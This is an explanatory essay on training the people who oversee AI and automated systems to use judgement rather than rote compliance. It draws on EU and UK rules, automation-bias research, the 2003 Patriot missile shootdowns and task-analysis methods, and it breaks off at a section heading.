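# Training the people who oversee AI systems to use judgement rather than comply

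## What operators are asked to do, and the two kinds of compliance

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks what an AI system produces or does, and can reject, correct or stop it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, and many organisations adopt it without any legal duty. An *operator* is someone whose job is to check, approve, monitor or stop what an AI or automated system does. Oversight is only worth having if operators notice when the system is wrong and act accordingly.

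Organisations can train operators to carry out the checking procedure correctly, or to reach a reasoned view of each case and act on it, even when that means going against the system, the procedure or a superior. The first aim is far easier to write into a course and to audit. Most of the evidence on the second comes from fields that automated early, such as air defence, aviation, medicine and security screening, and more recently from experiments in which people take advice from AI.

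### Four kinds of oversight work

Oversight jobs differ in how much the operator can see and how long they have to think. The most familiar job is reviewing recommendations one at a time. Remote biometric identification software, for example, compares a face from a camera with a database and proposes a match, and the operator decides whether that match is correct. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, forbids an organisation to act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

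Monitoring a running process is less structured work. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, describes an imaginary hospital whose system sorts incoming patients by urgency, using their symptoms, medical history and demographic details. The example has no human in the loop. Suppose a senior nurse monitored the queue without approving each placement. She would have to notice, with no prompt on the screen, that the sorting had started to go wrong, perhaps because patients with a certain kind of chest pain kept ending up at the bottom.

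Operators are also asked to approve the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A programmer's coding agent might pause for permission thirty times in an hour. Twenty-nine of the requests are to read a file or run a test, and the thirtieth is to delete a folder that holds the only copy of a customer's records. To judge that request, the programmer has to know what the agent has already done and what the command will do, and the deletion may be impossible to undo.

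Remote takeover gives operators the least time. A driverless shuttle stops at a lane closed by traffic cones and signals a control centre. The operator who answers was watching a different vehicle a moment ago. He has to work out the scene from a few camera images, decide whether the cones or something he hasn't seen yet stopped the shuttle, and then steer it or choose its path.

Engineers use the term *supervisory control* for work in which a computer runs the process and a person directs and monitors the computer. The nurse, the programmer and the remote driver all do it. The operator mostly sees the process through the computer's own displays and sensors, so a single fault can disrupt the process and also mislead the operator about its state. Someone who reviews individual recommendations, but gets through three hundred files a day, is in practice also supervising a stream, and has to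 decide, like the nurse, which items to examine closely.

### Judgement, and compliance with what

*Judgement* here means reaching one's own reasoned view of a case, which may agree or disagree with the system, the rule or a superior. *Compliance* means accepting the system's output, or carrying out the procedure, without forming such a view. They differ in how the operator reaches a decision, so the decision alone does not show which one occurred. Two reviewers can both click "accept", one after working through the file and the other out of habit. An *override*, an operator's decision to reject, change or stop what the system proposes or does, can also be made either with judgement or by rote.

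*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis by Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), uses a hiring example from the psychologist Markus Langer and his colleagues. An AI system selects candidates for interview, and its provider's fairness test requires the selection rate of any minority group to be at least 80% of the rate of the best-performing group. Ten men and ten women apply. The system selects four men and three women, rates of 0.40 and 0.30. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the list fails the test.

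Suppose the employer has told its recruiter to send back any list below 80%. She does the division, gets 75% and sends the list back. She has complied with a procedure instead of deferring to the machine, but she still hasn't formed a view on whether the selection was unfair. The procedure is a poor guide with numbers this small, because one more invitation to a woman would have moved the ratio from 75% to 100%. A recruiter exercising judgement would open the files, find the woman who came closest to an invitation, and ask why the system ranked her below the fourth man. She might still reject the list, or she might decide that it was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the deployer may reasonably decide it was fair, and that the provider's statistic does not bind the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law, where courts have relied more on context than on numerical thresholds.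 The procedure can also miss unfairness, since a list can pass at 85% even though the system has marked down every applicant with a career break.

Compliance with a superior works in the same way. If the recruiter signs the list because the head of department has already called it excellent, she has checked nothing. (If she opens the files, finds the list unfair and then gives way, her judgement was sound but she lacked authority in the workplace, which is a separate problem.) The two kinds of compliance also reinforce each other. *Task 5*, the ICO's guidance for organisations on preparing staff who use AI results, warns that people may defer to a system partly because they fear that going against it will create accountability or liability problems for them. So operators who appear to trust the machine may instead be wary of their employer. A course that gives operators a fixed list of triggers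 for rejecting the output may therefore only move them from one kind of compliance to the other.

### How reliance goes wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong advice, as when a verifier confirms a false face match because the software proposed it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the nurse overlooks a deteriorating patient whom the system has labelled non-urgent. Commission errors are the obvious danger when operators review recommendations, and omission errors are the obvious danger in monitoring, where the lack of an alert seems like evidence that nothing is wrong.

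*Complacency*, a related idea, means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. An operator who rarely checks a system that almost never fails, in a task where failures do little harm, may be using her time well. She is complacent only if the failure rate and the stakes call for more checking than she does. Laux and Ruschemeier report that psychologists understand automation bias, too, mainly as a matter of where people direct their attention, and that the phenomenon is old and well documented in aviation. They list many suspected causes, including tiredness, workload, the complexity of the task, the design of the interface, the operator's training and conscientiousness, and whether anyone holds the operator accountable for the outcome.

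People can also trust a system too little. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people trust an algorithm less than a human even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate. The ICO uses the term automation-distrust bias for the tendency to disregard a system out of scepticism. The goal is therefore *appropriate reliance* rather than simply more overrides. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

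Suppose a system handles 100 cases and gets 95 right. An operator who accepts everything leaves five errors. A more sceptical operator rejects ten outputs. Four of her rejections correct errors, but the other six turn correct outputs into mistakes, so seven cases end up wrong despite her impressive record of catching errors. Whether she has made things worse depends on how serious the errors are. If each of the four was a wrongful arrest and each of the six a short delay, most people would prefer her result. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act may embody a similar preference, since automation bias is the only cognitive bias it names. On their reading, lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as it does not shift decisions to machines. They add that people still bear the consequences of wrong overrides, including those whose cases the operator gets wrong.

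### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft that explains why good oversight is hard to get. In her account, a designer who thinks of people as slow and unreliable automates whatever the technology allows and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job and can make the remaining parts harder. The operator is left mainly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

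Operators who take over from an automatic system need skill, which fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again at the controls. They also need knowledge of the process, which people build up by working with it and seeing the results, and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. An operator who runs a plant by hand always has that picture, but one who steps in at an alarm has to construct it under pressure. The circumstances are probably unusual, since the automatic system would have coped with ordinary ones, so the operator needs more skill than average despite having had less practice.

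Monitoring the system is no easier, because people are bad at sustaining attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. More fundamentally, if the designer gave the decision to a computer because it can process more information faster, the operator cannot check that decision in real time by the same method. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence to fill the gaps in written procedures, which cannot cover every situation. She also observed that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training that person. She expected problems to appear later, because the first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and their successors would lack that experience.

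Her argument had support from the industrial and laboratory studies of the time, but she did not test a training programme. It fits remote takeover almost exactly. It fits the review of single recommendations less well, because a reviewer often has the whole file and some time, though a reviewer who never writes an assessment from scratch also loses practice at writing one. The European Parliament made a similar point while the AI Act was being drafted. In a passage that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, it warned that people working alongside AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills, and called for oversight "based on appropriate training". The final recitals of the Act, its explanatory preamble, no longer contain that explicit warning.

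### What the law requires

The AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 14 applies to providers, who must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, decide in any particular situation to disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also enable these people "to remain aware" of automation bias. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

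Deployers have their own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Paragraph 2 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and paragraph 3 leaves them free to organise their own resources and activities for that purpose. Neither article defines competence or describes the training.

A third provision, Article 4, concerns AI literacy, roughly the skills and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way. It covers AI systems generally, high-risk or not. Its original wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 4*, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that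 wording on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Lawmakers explained that a stringent duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, Articles 14 and 26 among them. The old timetable had every part of the Act in application by 2 August 2027. The new dates are these:

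| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III (hiring and biometric identification, for example) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in use before the rules apply | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

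Other systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. So in October 2026 the softened literacy duty is in force, but the duty to give overseers competence, training and authority is not.

Laux and Ruschemeier find a mismatch in how the Act distributes responsibility for automation bias. The provider has the express duty to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's offices. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, staffing, training and the working environment, which also affect the bias. They argue for reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness wherever they control the causes. They call this reading possible and plausible, but it is not settled law.

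Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone can enforce a duty about awareness, because awareness is an internal state. One bad decision rarely proves bias. Proving it usually takes many decisions, and people often disagree about what the correct outcome was, as with the hiring list. A court would probably depend on expert witnesses, who might look at what the operators had been told, or at time stamps that show a reviewer approving files faster than anyone could read them. Providers have an obvious temptation to treat the duty as a notice to print in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. The most demanding option they consider is to test each oversight scheme experimentally for automation bias, but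 they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

Under British data protection law, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and the ICO's draft applies that test to what happens in practice. An operator who merely complies with the machine may therefore not count as meaningfully involved. This is apparently common in recruitment. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", according to the legal publisher Chambers, which quotes the finding. Many had described their tools as decision-support, according to the privacy-law site Inside Privacy.

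The ICO is also more specific than the EU about what reviewers should learn. Its guidance on preparing staff lists four subjects: the basics of how machine learning works; the limitations of AI and automated decision support; the benefits and risks of using such systems to assist human judgement rather than replace it; and how to manage cognitive biases, including both excessive trust and excessive distrust. Under the guidance, trainers should explain error bars and confidence intervals, avoid describing AI in human terms, and teach reviewers to apply statistical results to each individual's circumstances. The guidance was still in place in July 2026, with no notice of withdrawal. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a consultation draft of 31 March, is due to replace the regulator's older guidance on automated decisions rather than this one, and will inform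 a statutory code of practice on AI.

The ICO recommends worked examples but does not specify how many cases a reviewer should practise on, how often the system should be wrong in them, or what performance would show that the reviewer had learned anything. *AI literacy*, published by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the EU's AI Act deliberately prescribes no training format, level of attainment or certificate, because organisations differ too much for one solution. It advises organisations to evaluate their measures and to record the content, duration and participants. Such records do not show whether any participant would catch a wrong output, and researchers dispute whether training can reduce automation bias at all.

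## Patriot missile crews: what training by drill produced

Investigators have rarely examined operator training as closely as they did in the US Army's Patriot missile units. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American units fired it in 11 engagements. Nine were successful against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

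Much of the public analysis of these shootdowns comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of them. The reports of the Army's boards of inquiry are classified, and outsiders know them largely through the short passages Hawley quotes.

### The two shootdowns

Patriot's radar tracks each object in the air, and its computer classifies the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other threat. Each battery (a firing unit) has a control van, where a tactical control officer and an assistant supervise the computer. In semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes.

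In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Letting a computer run that battle was reasonable, because commanders in a nuclear war would accept very high risks. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where a computer more easily mistakes one object for another. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised units not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to handle every step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army left the war trusting the automatic mode.

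In 2003 the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed a crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify objects, but nobody had put this into the crews' training or procedures, so the crew had been given no reason to doubt what their screen showed.

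After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the computer in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from battalion level, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor steered itself on the final approach with its own seeker, which picked up the F/A-18 because there was no ballistic missile to find.

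An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence after launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft, and he thinks the crews in both incidents did what they had been trained to do.

The Tornado shootdown fits the definition of a commission error, since the crew acted on a wrong classification. The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to categorize. The crews did treat a false track as real, but the launch resulted from a command whose effect the director had misjudged. The director's *mental model*, the internal picture of a system that a person uses to predict what it will do, was wrong. A warning about automation bias would probably not have helped.

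### What the drills taught

The Army board criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over the "exercise of high-level judgment". Units taught the air battle as a routine to master, much as they taught soldiers to pack up and move the equipment. Patriot's culture also emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", in words that Hawley quotes. A crew that followed the drill was therefore also deferring to the computer.

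In 2004 the commander of the Army's air defence centre asked the laboratory to explain what had gone wrong. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) gives the fullest account of the training. It starts from a standard for the operator's role called *positive human control*, which means that decisions to shoot or not to shoot rest on conscious problem solving and discernment, not on automation bias or uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. This standard is stricter than the official usage. According to Hawley, the Pentagon had long required positive human control without clearly defining it, and officials treated the requirement as met if there was a person at the console.

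Hawley and colleagues list eight bad practices that they saw routinely in Army training and call "Training Demons":

| Practice | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Inadequate job and task analysis (the study of what a job requires, made before its training is designed) | Trainers do not know what to train |
| Enthusiasm for simulators, games and fads | Units acquire equipment before deciding what to practise on it |
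| Courses of fixed length | Everyone finishes together, whether or not they have reached the standard |
| Teaching about the job | Trainees can describe the work but cannot do it |
| Free play | Crews run scenarios without close supervision or useful feedback |
| Poorly defined standards | Trainees pass separate tasks without showing that they can do the whole job |
| Neglected reviews after exercises | Trainees never learn why a decision was good or bad |
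| Folk wisdom | Units assume that anyone who can do the job can teach it |

A trainee could meet every task standard and still be, in the laboratory's word, "clueless" about the battle, because such standards suit jobs like setting up the equipment, where the steps come in a fixed order and an examiner can time each one. In an air battle, what the crew should do next depends on what they see, and several different sequences may lead to equally good results.

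Suppose an examiner times a trainee as she brings launchers from standby to ready. She does it quickly and correctly, and passes. The examiner has not asked whether she knows that in automatic mode the same action can fire a missile.

*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that experts in the Patriot community compare the entry-level crew certificate to a learner's permit. A newly certified crew could cope when things were as they appeared, but might struggle when they were not. The board was referring to this certificate when it called the system too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley and Mares therefore warn commanders not to equate a certified crew with a fully qualified one.

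The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot in 2004 and recommended training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". The laboratory agreed but thought that copying the events of 2003 into the simulator would not be enough, because they were examples of a much larger class and the next failure would probably look different. If a false missile track turns up in every course, responding to it soon becomes another drill. Hawley and colleagues estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start to game it. They also warn against making crews too suspicious, since a crew that distrusts every warning may hold fire against a real ballistic missile.

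### How long other operators prepare

The laboratory also compared preparation times. In 2006 a US Army officer could qualify as a tactical control officer in about eight months, with roughly four months of Patriot training and as little as four on the job. An enlisted assistant could qualify in about nine months, nearly five of them on a course that spent more than half its time on maintenance.

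Israel, which also operates Patriot, took at least 31 months to fully qualify a tactical control officer. Recruits trained for four months, spent at least four more as junior assistants, and then trained for another two. The best sergeants could become officer candidates and take seven months of courses. They then spent a year in a unit, with extensive simulator practice, and a final two months training in tactics. Operators who later failed a periodic examination automatically lost their place on alert crews.

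American en route air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft between airports, needed 28 to 40 months of training. They spent the first four months at an academy with about two instructors for every student, one to mentor and one to check skills. They spent the rest as apprentices at the centre where they would work.

Hawley and colleagues compare these figures with an estimate by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. Both comparison groups exceed that amount, but the American crews fall far short of it.

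None of this shows that longer preparation would have saved either aircraft. The laboratory gives no error rates for the Israeli crews, so we can't tell whether the extra months reduced errors. The totals also mix training with ordinary service, and the American figures are estimates from conversations with experts. Israel promotes its best sergeants, and the controllers pass aptitude tests before they start, so any advantage they have may come partly from selection. Hawley and colleagues disclaim any "right" length of preparation. The comparison is better evidence against the idea that such a job inherently takes eight months to prepare for.

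### The Navy after the USS Vincennes

The US Navy had faced a similar problem fifteen years earlier, in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner. The Navy then spent more than ten years researching how crews make such decisions.

According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy found that the main influence on the quality of decisions in battle is *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The Navy also found that this awareness depends on deep technical and tactical knowledge, so better displays can't supply it to a marginally skilled operator. It concluded that Aegis training must develop decision-making for situations outside the routine drills, and that ships must train whole teams as well as individuals, because a crew's performance depends on more than its members'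 individual skills.

These are close to the laboratory's recommendations for Patriot, which gain some support because a different service reached similar ones after a different accident. The laboratory does not say whether Aegis crews made fewer mistakes afterwards, so the parallel is better evidence that it identified the problem correctly than that its recommendations would fix it.

Aegis also organised the work differently from Patriot. A cruiser has a combat information centre, whereas two people in a van conducted a Patriot engagement. After 2003 the Army tried adding a Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to the Navy's combat information centre, to the battalion command post. The Army hoped it would give decision makers a fuller picture, if it could do so quickly enough. Part of what the Army took from the Navy was therefore a change in who sees what information, which training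 alone cannot produce.

The Army could have learned from the Vincennes much earlier. Hawley reviewed some 20 years of human-factors assessments of Patriot and found no mention of the case, although specialists had discussed it widely.

### What the Army changed

The most direct repair was a new control setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Under this setting, an operator must explicitly consent before Patriot engages a track. This gives crews the second look they had tried to get by putting launchers on standby. Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had also accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught trainees how to query the system about its classifications.

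Changing how crews learned proved harder. In 2005 and 2006 the laboratory watched a unit prepare to test new Patriot software, written partly to correct the faults of 2003. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach the required standard. Hawley wrote that during the test, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent".

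The laboratory then worked with the Army's air defence school to demonstrate *deliberate practice*, extended practice under a coach who gives immediate, expert feedback. Experienced soldiers taught crew members from an operational unit. Hawley reports positive results in Armed Forces Journal but gives no figures. Units could acquire the extra training equipment afterwards, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which his team considered the most important part.

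The Army's personnel system helps to explain this, because it moved people to new posts before they had time to become expert. The way the Army handled test results also helps to explain it. When a test revealed a hardware fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it, but the Army's independent evaluator could not require such a plan from the commands responsible for training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become substantially longer and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

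### What Patriot personnel said in 2019

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019). Each participant sorted eight cards, one for each problem in the research literature, by how much the problem could harm a mission. A score of 8 marks the most harmful.

| Problem | Mean score |
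|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Inability to combine critical information into situation awareness | 5.6 |
| Insufficient understanding of one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Fixing attention on one thing and neglecting the rest | 4.8 |
| Losing track of which mode the system is in | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks when information conflicts | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
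| Doing two crew members' jobs at once | 2.8 |

The top answer fits the F/A-18 incident well. The soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. An operator might know which setting to adjust after a particular message without knowing how that affected the system's performance.

The low ranking of automation bias is harder to interpret. Most of the soldiers said the Army had stressed the consequences of this bias so heavily that they would never simply defer to the system on a decision to fire. The training may have worked, but soldiers who defer to the machine without noticing would give the same answer, so interviews can't show whether it did. The warrant officers, who are the technical specialists, worried about the bias more than other groups did, though the groups were too small for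 a statistical comparison. More experienced personnel also saw a risk that crews would become less vigilant and rely more on the machine over shifts of 12 to 24 hours.

Drzymala and colleagues suggest that bias can result from ignorance. An operator who does not know how a maintenance fault affects the radar has little basis for questioning what the screen shows. On this view, the first and seventh rows of the table describe partly the same problem, and warnings about bias will achieve little unless operators also learn how the system works.

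Their seven proposals mostly follow from that. They want trainers to explain why the system behaves as it does, including its limits, instead of adding more procedures. Crews would practise thinking through the less immediate consequences of the system's actions, partly in team exercises away from the equipment. Early in the course, trainees would build a mental model of how the system, the crew and the chain of command fit together. Crews would also study crew resource management, an aviation method for making full use of the available people and resources, and learn which data and messages they need for situation awareness. Soldiers would train in one another's roles before deployment. Finally, evaluators would use standard measures of supervisory skills, alongside outcomes such as whether the crew destroyed the incoming missile. The study did not test any of these proposals.

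### Was it the training or the machine?

Even if all the criticisms of the training are right, the machine could still be blamed. Both incidents began with a false picture on the screen, and testers had known about the classification problem for years. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for it, but nobody tested whether they could. The automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley's own causal model begins with the design, where engineers automated functions without working out what this left for people to do. Training comes later, alongside inexperienced crews and the culture of trust.

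For the Tornado, this explanation seems the stronger one. A crew who knew the classification was unreliable might have hesitated, but they would also have needed other evidence to check it against, and they had less than ten seconds. The case for training is stronger for the F/A-18, because the director needed to know and remember one fact about automatic mode. Even there, a control such as Weapon Safe protects against the mistake whether or not anyone remembers that fact.

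The record does not show how much each cause contributed, because there were only two incidents and no comparison group of crews trained differently. The often-quoted error rate of 18%, two engagements out of 11, covers only the occasions when Patriot fired. It leaves out every time a crew correctly held fire, so it does not measure the crews' judgement. The later test does not separate the causes either. Hawley points out that when the crews in a test are badly prepared, nobody can tell whether a poor result is due to the system, the crews or both.

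By 2017, Hawley had become less confident in training. He still thought that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, but he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He also thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise one reliably.

Crews still need training when the design improves. The laboratory was mildly surprised to find that each change to the controls altered how crews used the system, and so created something new to teach. Weapon Safe, for example, stops Patriot from firing until an operator consents, but a crew that has only practised the drill can consent without considering the track.

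## Deciding which decisions need judgement, and designing the programme

The Patriot crews trusted a machine that was sometimes wrong. In many jobs, though, the machine is right more often than the person checking it, and a course that encourages operators to disagree with it will lead to worse decisions. Before teaching operators to use their judgement, course designers need to know which decisions benefit from it.

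### The case for compliance

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with formulas by the 1940s, and in 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty of their studies in a book. Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will reoffend. A psychologist can read the file and form an impression, which Meehl called clinical prediction. A clerk can instead enter the same facts into an equation derived from past cases, which Meehl called statistical prediction and later writers often call mechanical prediction.

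An equation usually predicts at least as well as human judgement. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* drew on 136 studies of many different outcomes and found mechanical prediction almost always equal or superior. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled earlier studies and found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average, though it did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. When the two are equally accurate, the equation still has the advantage of giving the same answer whenever the facts are the same.

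Reviewers of this research attribute the difference to how people combine information. People gather information well, but they are worse than an equation at weighing several pieces together. An operator who rereads the facts that the system has already used is repeating the weighing, which is the step people do worst.

Those studies compared people's judgement with a formula's. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied managers who had a formula's advice and could overrule it. The managers' firms used a test to rate applicants green, yellow or red but let managers hire whom they liked. The economists counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went without an offer. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. The economists concluded that managers often overruled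 the test because they were biased or mistaken, and not only because they knew something it had missed. Because the study compared managers, some individual exceptions may still have been wise.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. Adding the AI tended to help where people were more accurate than the AI, while adding people tended to hurt where the AI was more accurate. The meta-analysis didn't compare training courses, so its results don't rule out that trained operators would do better. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that overseers can miss a system's errors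 and introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own.

Some invented numbers show how this happens. A system makes 1,000 recommendations, each either right or wrong, and gets 950 right. An officer who judges the same files unaided is right 80% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the system's. She disagrees with it on 230 files, and if she overrides it every time, she corrects 40 errors and creates 190. Now suppose she telephones each claimant first, and what she learns raises her accuracy to 98%. She then disagrees on only 68 files, and overriding corrects 49 errors and creates 19. If a wrong entry in the file can mislead both her and the system, judging from the file alone works even less well than the first calculation suggests.

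So organisations should train for an override only where the operator has information or competence that the system lacks. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts, from a man's habits, that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. But people often think they have this kind of information when they don't, as the hiring managers perhaps did. Designers should therefore use evidence to determine in advance, for each kind of decision, whether operators have such an advantage, rather than leave operators to judge this by feel.

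This evidence is limited to predictions, where a later event shows who was right. Many official decisions apply a legal standard such as "exceptional hardship", and no later event will settle whether the hardship was exceptional. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, record the hope that people are better than AI at weighing ethical considerations and judging unusual individual cases, but also report that critics want evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone requires them to. An organisation that relies on its operators' sense of fairness should at least be able to name a case that the system would get wrong and a competent person would get right.

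### Finding the decisions

The rest of this section uses one invented example. A benefits agency has an AI system that reads wage records, an appointment log and an address register, and recommends stopping payments to people who no longer seem to qualify. An officer accepts or rejects each recommendation. She can also read scanned letters and telephone people, which the system cannot do.

Ordinary job and task analysis starts with what trainees must be able to do on the job. The analyst breaks this down into component activities, including mental ones, until reaching skills trainees already have. Hawley and colleagues explain that the conventional form of this analysis, like the Patriot task standards, suits work whose steps follow a fixed order. Part of the officer's job is like that. She opens the recommendation, confirms the claimant's identity, checks the dates and records the result.

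She would not learn from the same list what to look for when a file seems odd. The list may also be out of date, because a thorough analysis is expensive and developers are tempted to revise an old one instead. The benefits agency might take the task list from when officers worked out entitlement by hand and add "review AI recommendation". The Defense Science Board wrote in 2003 that the US Army rarely performed this analysis properly, and called the failure an "original sin" that harms training for as long as most systems are in use.

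Sterz and colleagues describe a technique, conformal prediction, that engineers can use to partly automate the choice of which decisions go to a person. The system proposes a set of possible answers, and the designers choose the minimum probability, say 95%, that the set contains the correct one. If the set holds a single answer, the decision goes ahead automatically. If it holds several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, restricting the person to the proposed set produced more accurate decisions. The technique picks out cases that are uncertain on the data the system has, so it would miss a claimant who looks like a clear case for stopping payment because the decisive fact is in a letter the system can't read.

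Designers can find decisions of that kind using *cognitive task analysis*, a family of methods for discovering what skilled people notice, know and weigh up as they work. A well-known example is the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s from interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer goes through one real incident with an experienced person several times, in more depth each time.

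They begin by choosing an incident in which the person's own decision mattered and a less experienced colleague might have acted differently. At the benefits agency, the interviewer asks a veteran officer about a recommendation she nearly accepted. She remembers a man who had missed three appointments in a row.

Then they build a timeline. The officer opened the file at ten past nine, saw the three absences and was about to accept the recommendation. Instead, she glanced at the man's history and saw that he had attended every appointment for four years. At twenty past, she opened his scanned post and found two letters that had come back undelivered. She telephoned his sister, who said he was in hospital, and by ten o'clock she had rejected the recommendation. The interviewer reads the sequence back so that the officer can correct it, and marks each point at which she could have done something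 else.

On the next pass the interviewer probes those points for cues and options, asking her what she saw, what else she considered doing, what she expected the sister to say, and what a trainee would have missed. She had reacted to the sudden break in a long, regular record. The absences themselves had hardly worried her, because many claimants miss appointments. She had thought of sending another letter, but the returned post suggested that he would not get it.

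Finally, the interviewer varies the facts. Would she have phoned if he had missed appointments every winter? What if the file had no relative's number, or the payment was due to stop at noon? Her answers show how far the cue applies and give the designers variations for later exercises.

The method depends on memory, and people often remember their reasons as neater than they were, especially when the case ended well. A veteran's confidence doesn't show that her cues work either, since the hiring managers were presumably confident in theirs. The agency should pull past files with a sudden break in attendance and count how often contact revealed a good reason for the break. If it rarely did, the cue does not belong in the course. An agency that has just installed its system also has nobody yet experienced in reviewing its output. It can interview people who decided such cases by hand, but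 it has to study the system's errors separately.

### Sorting six decisions

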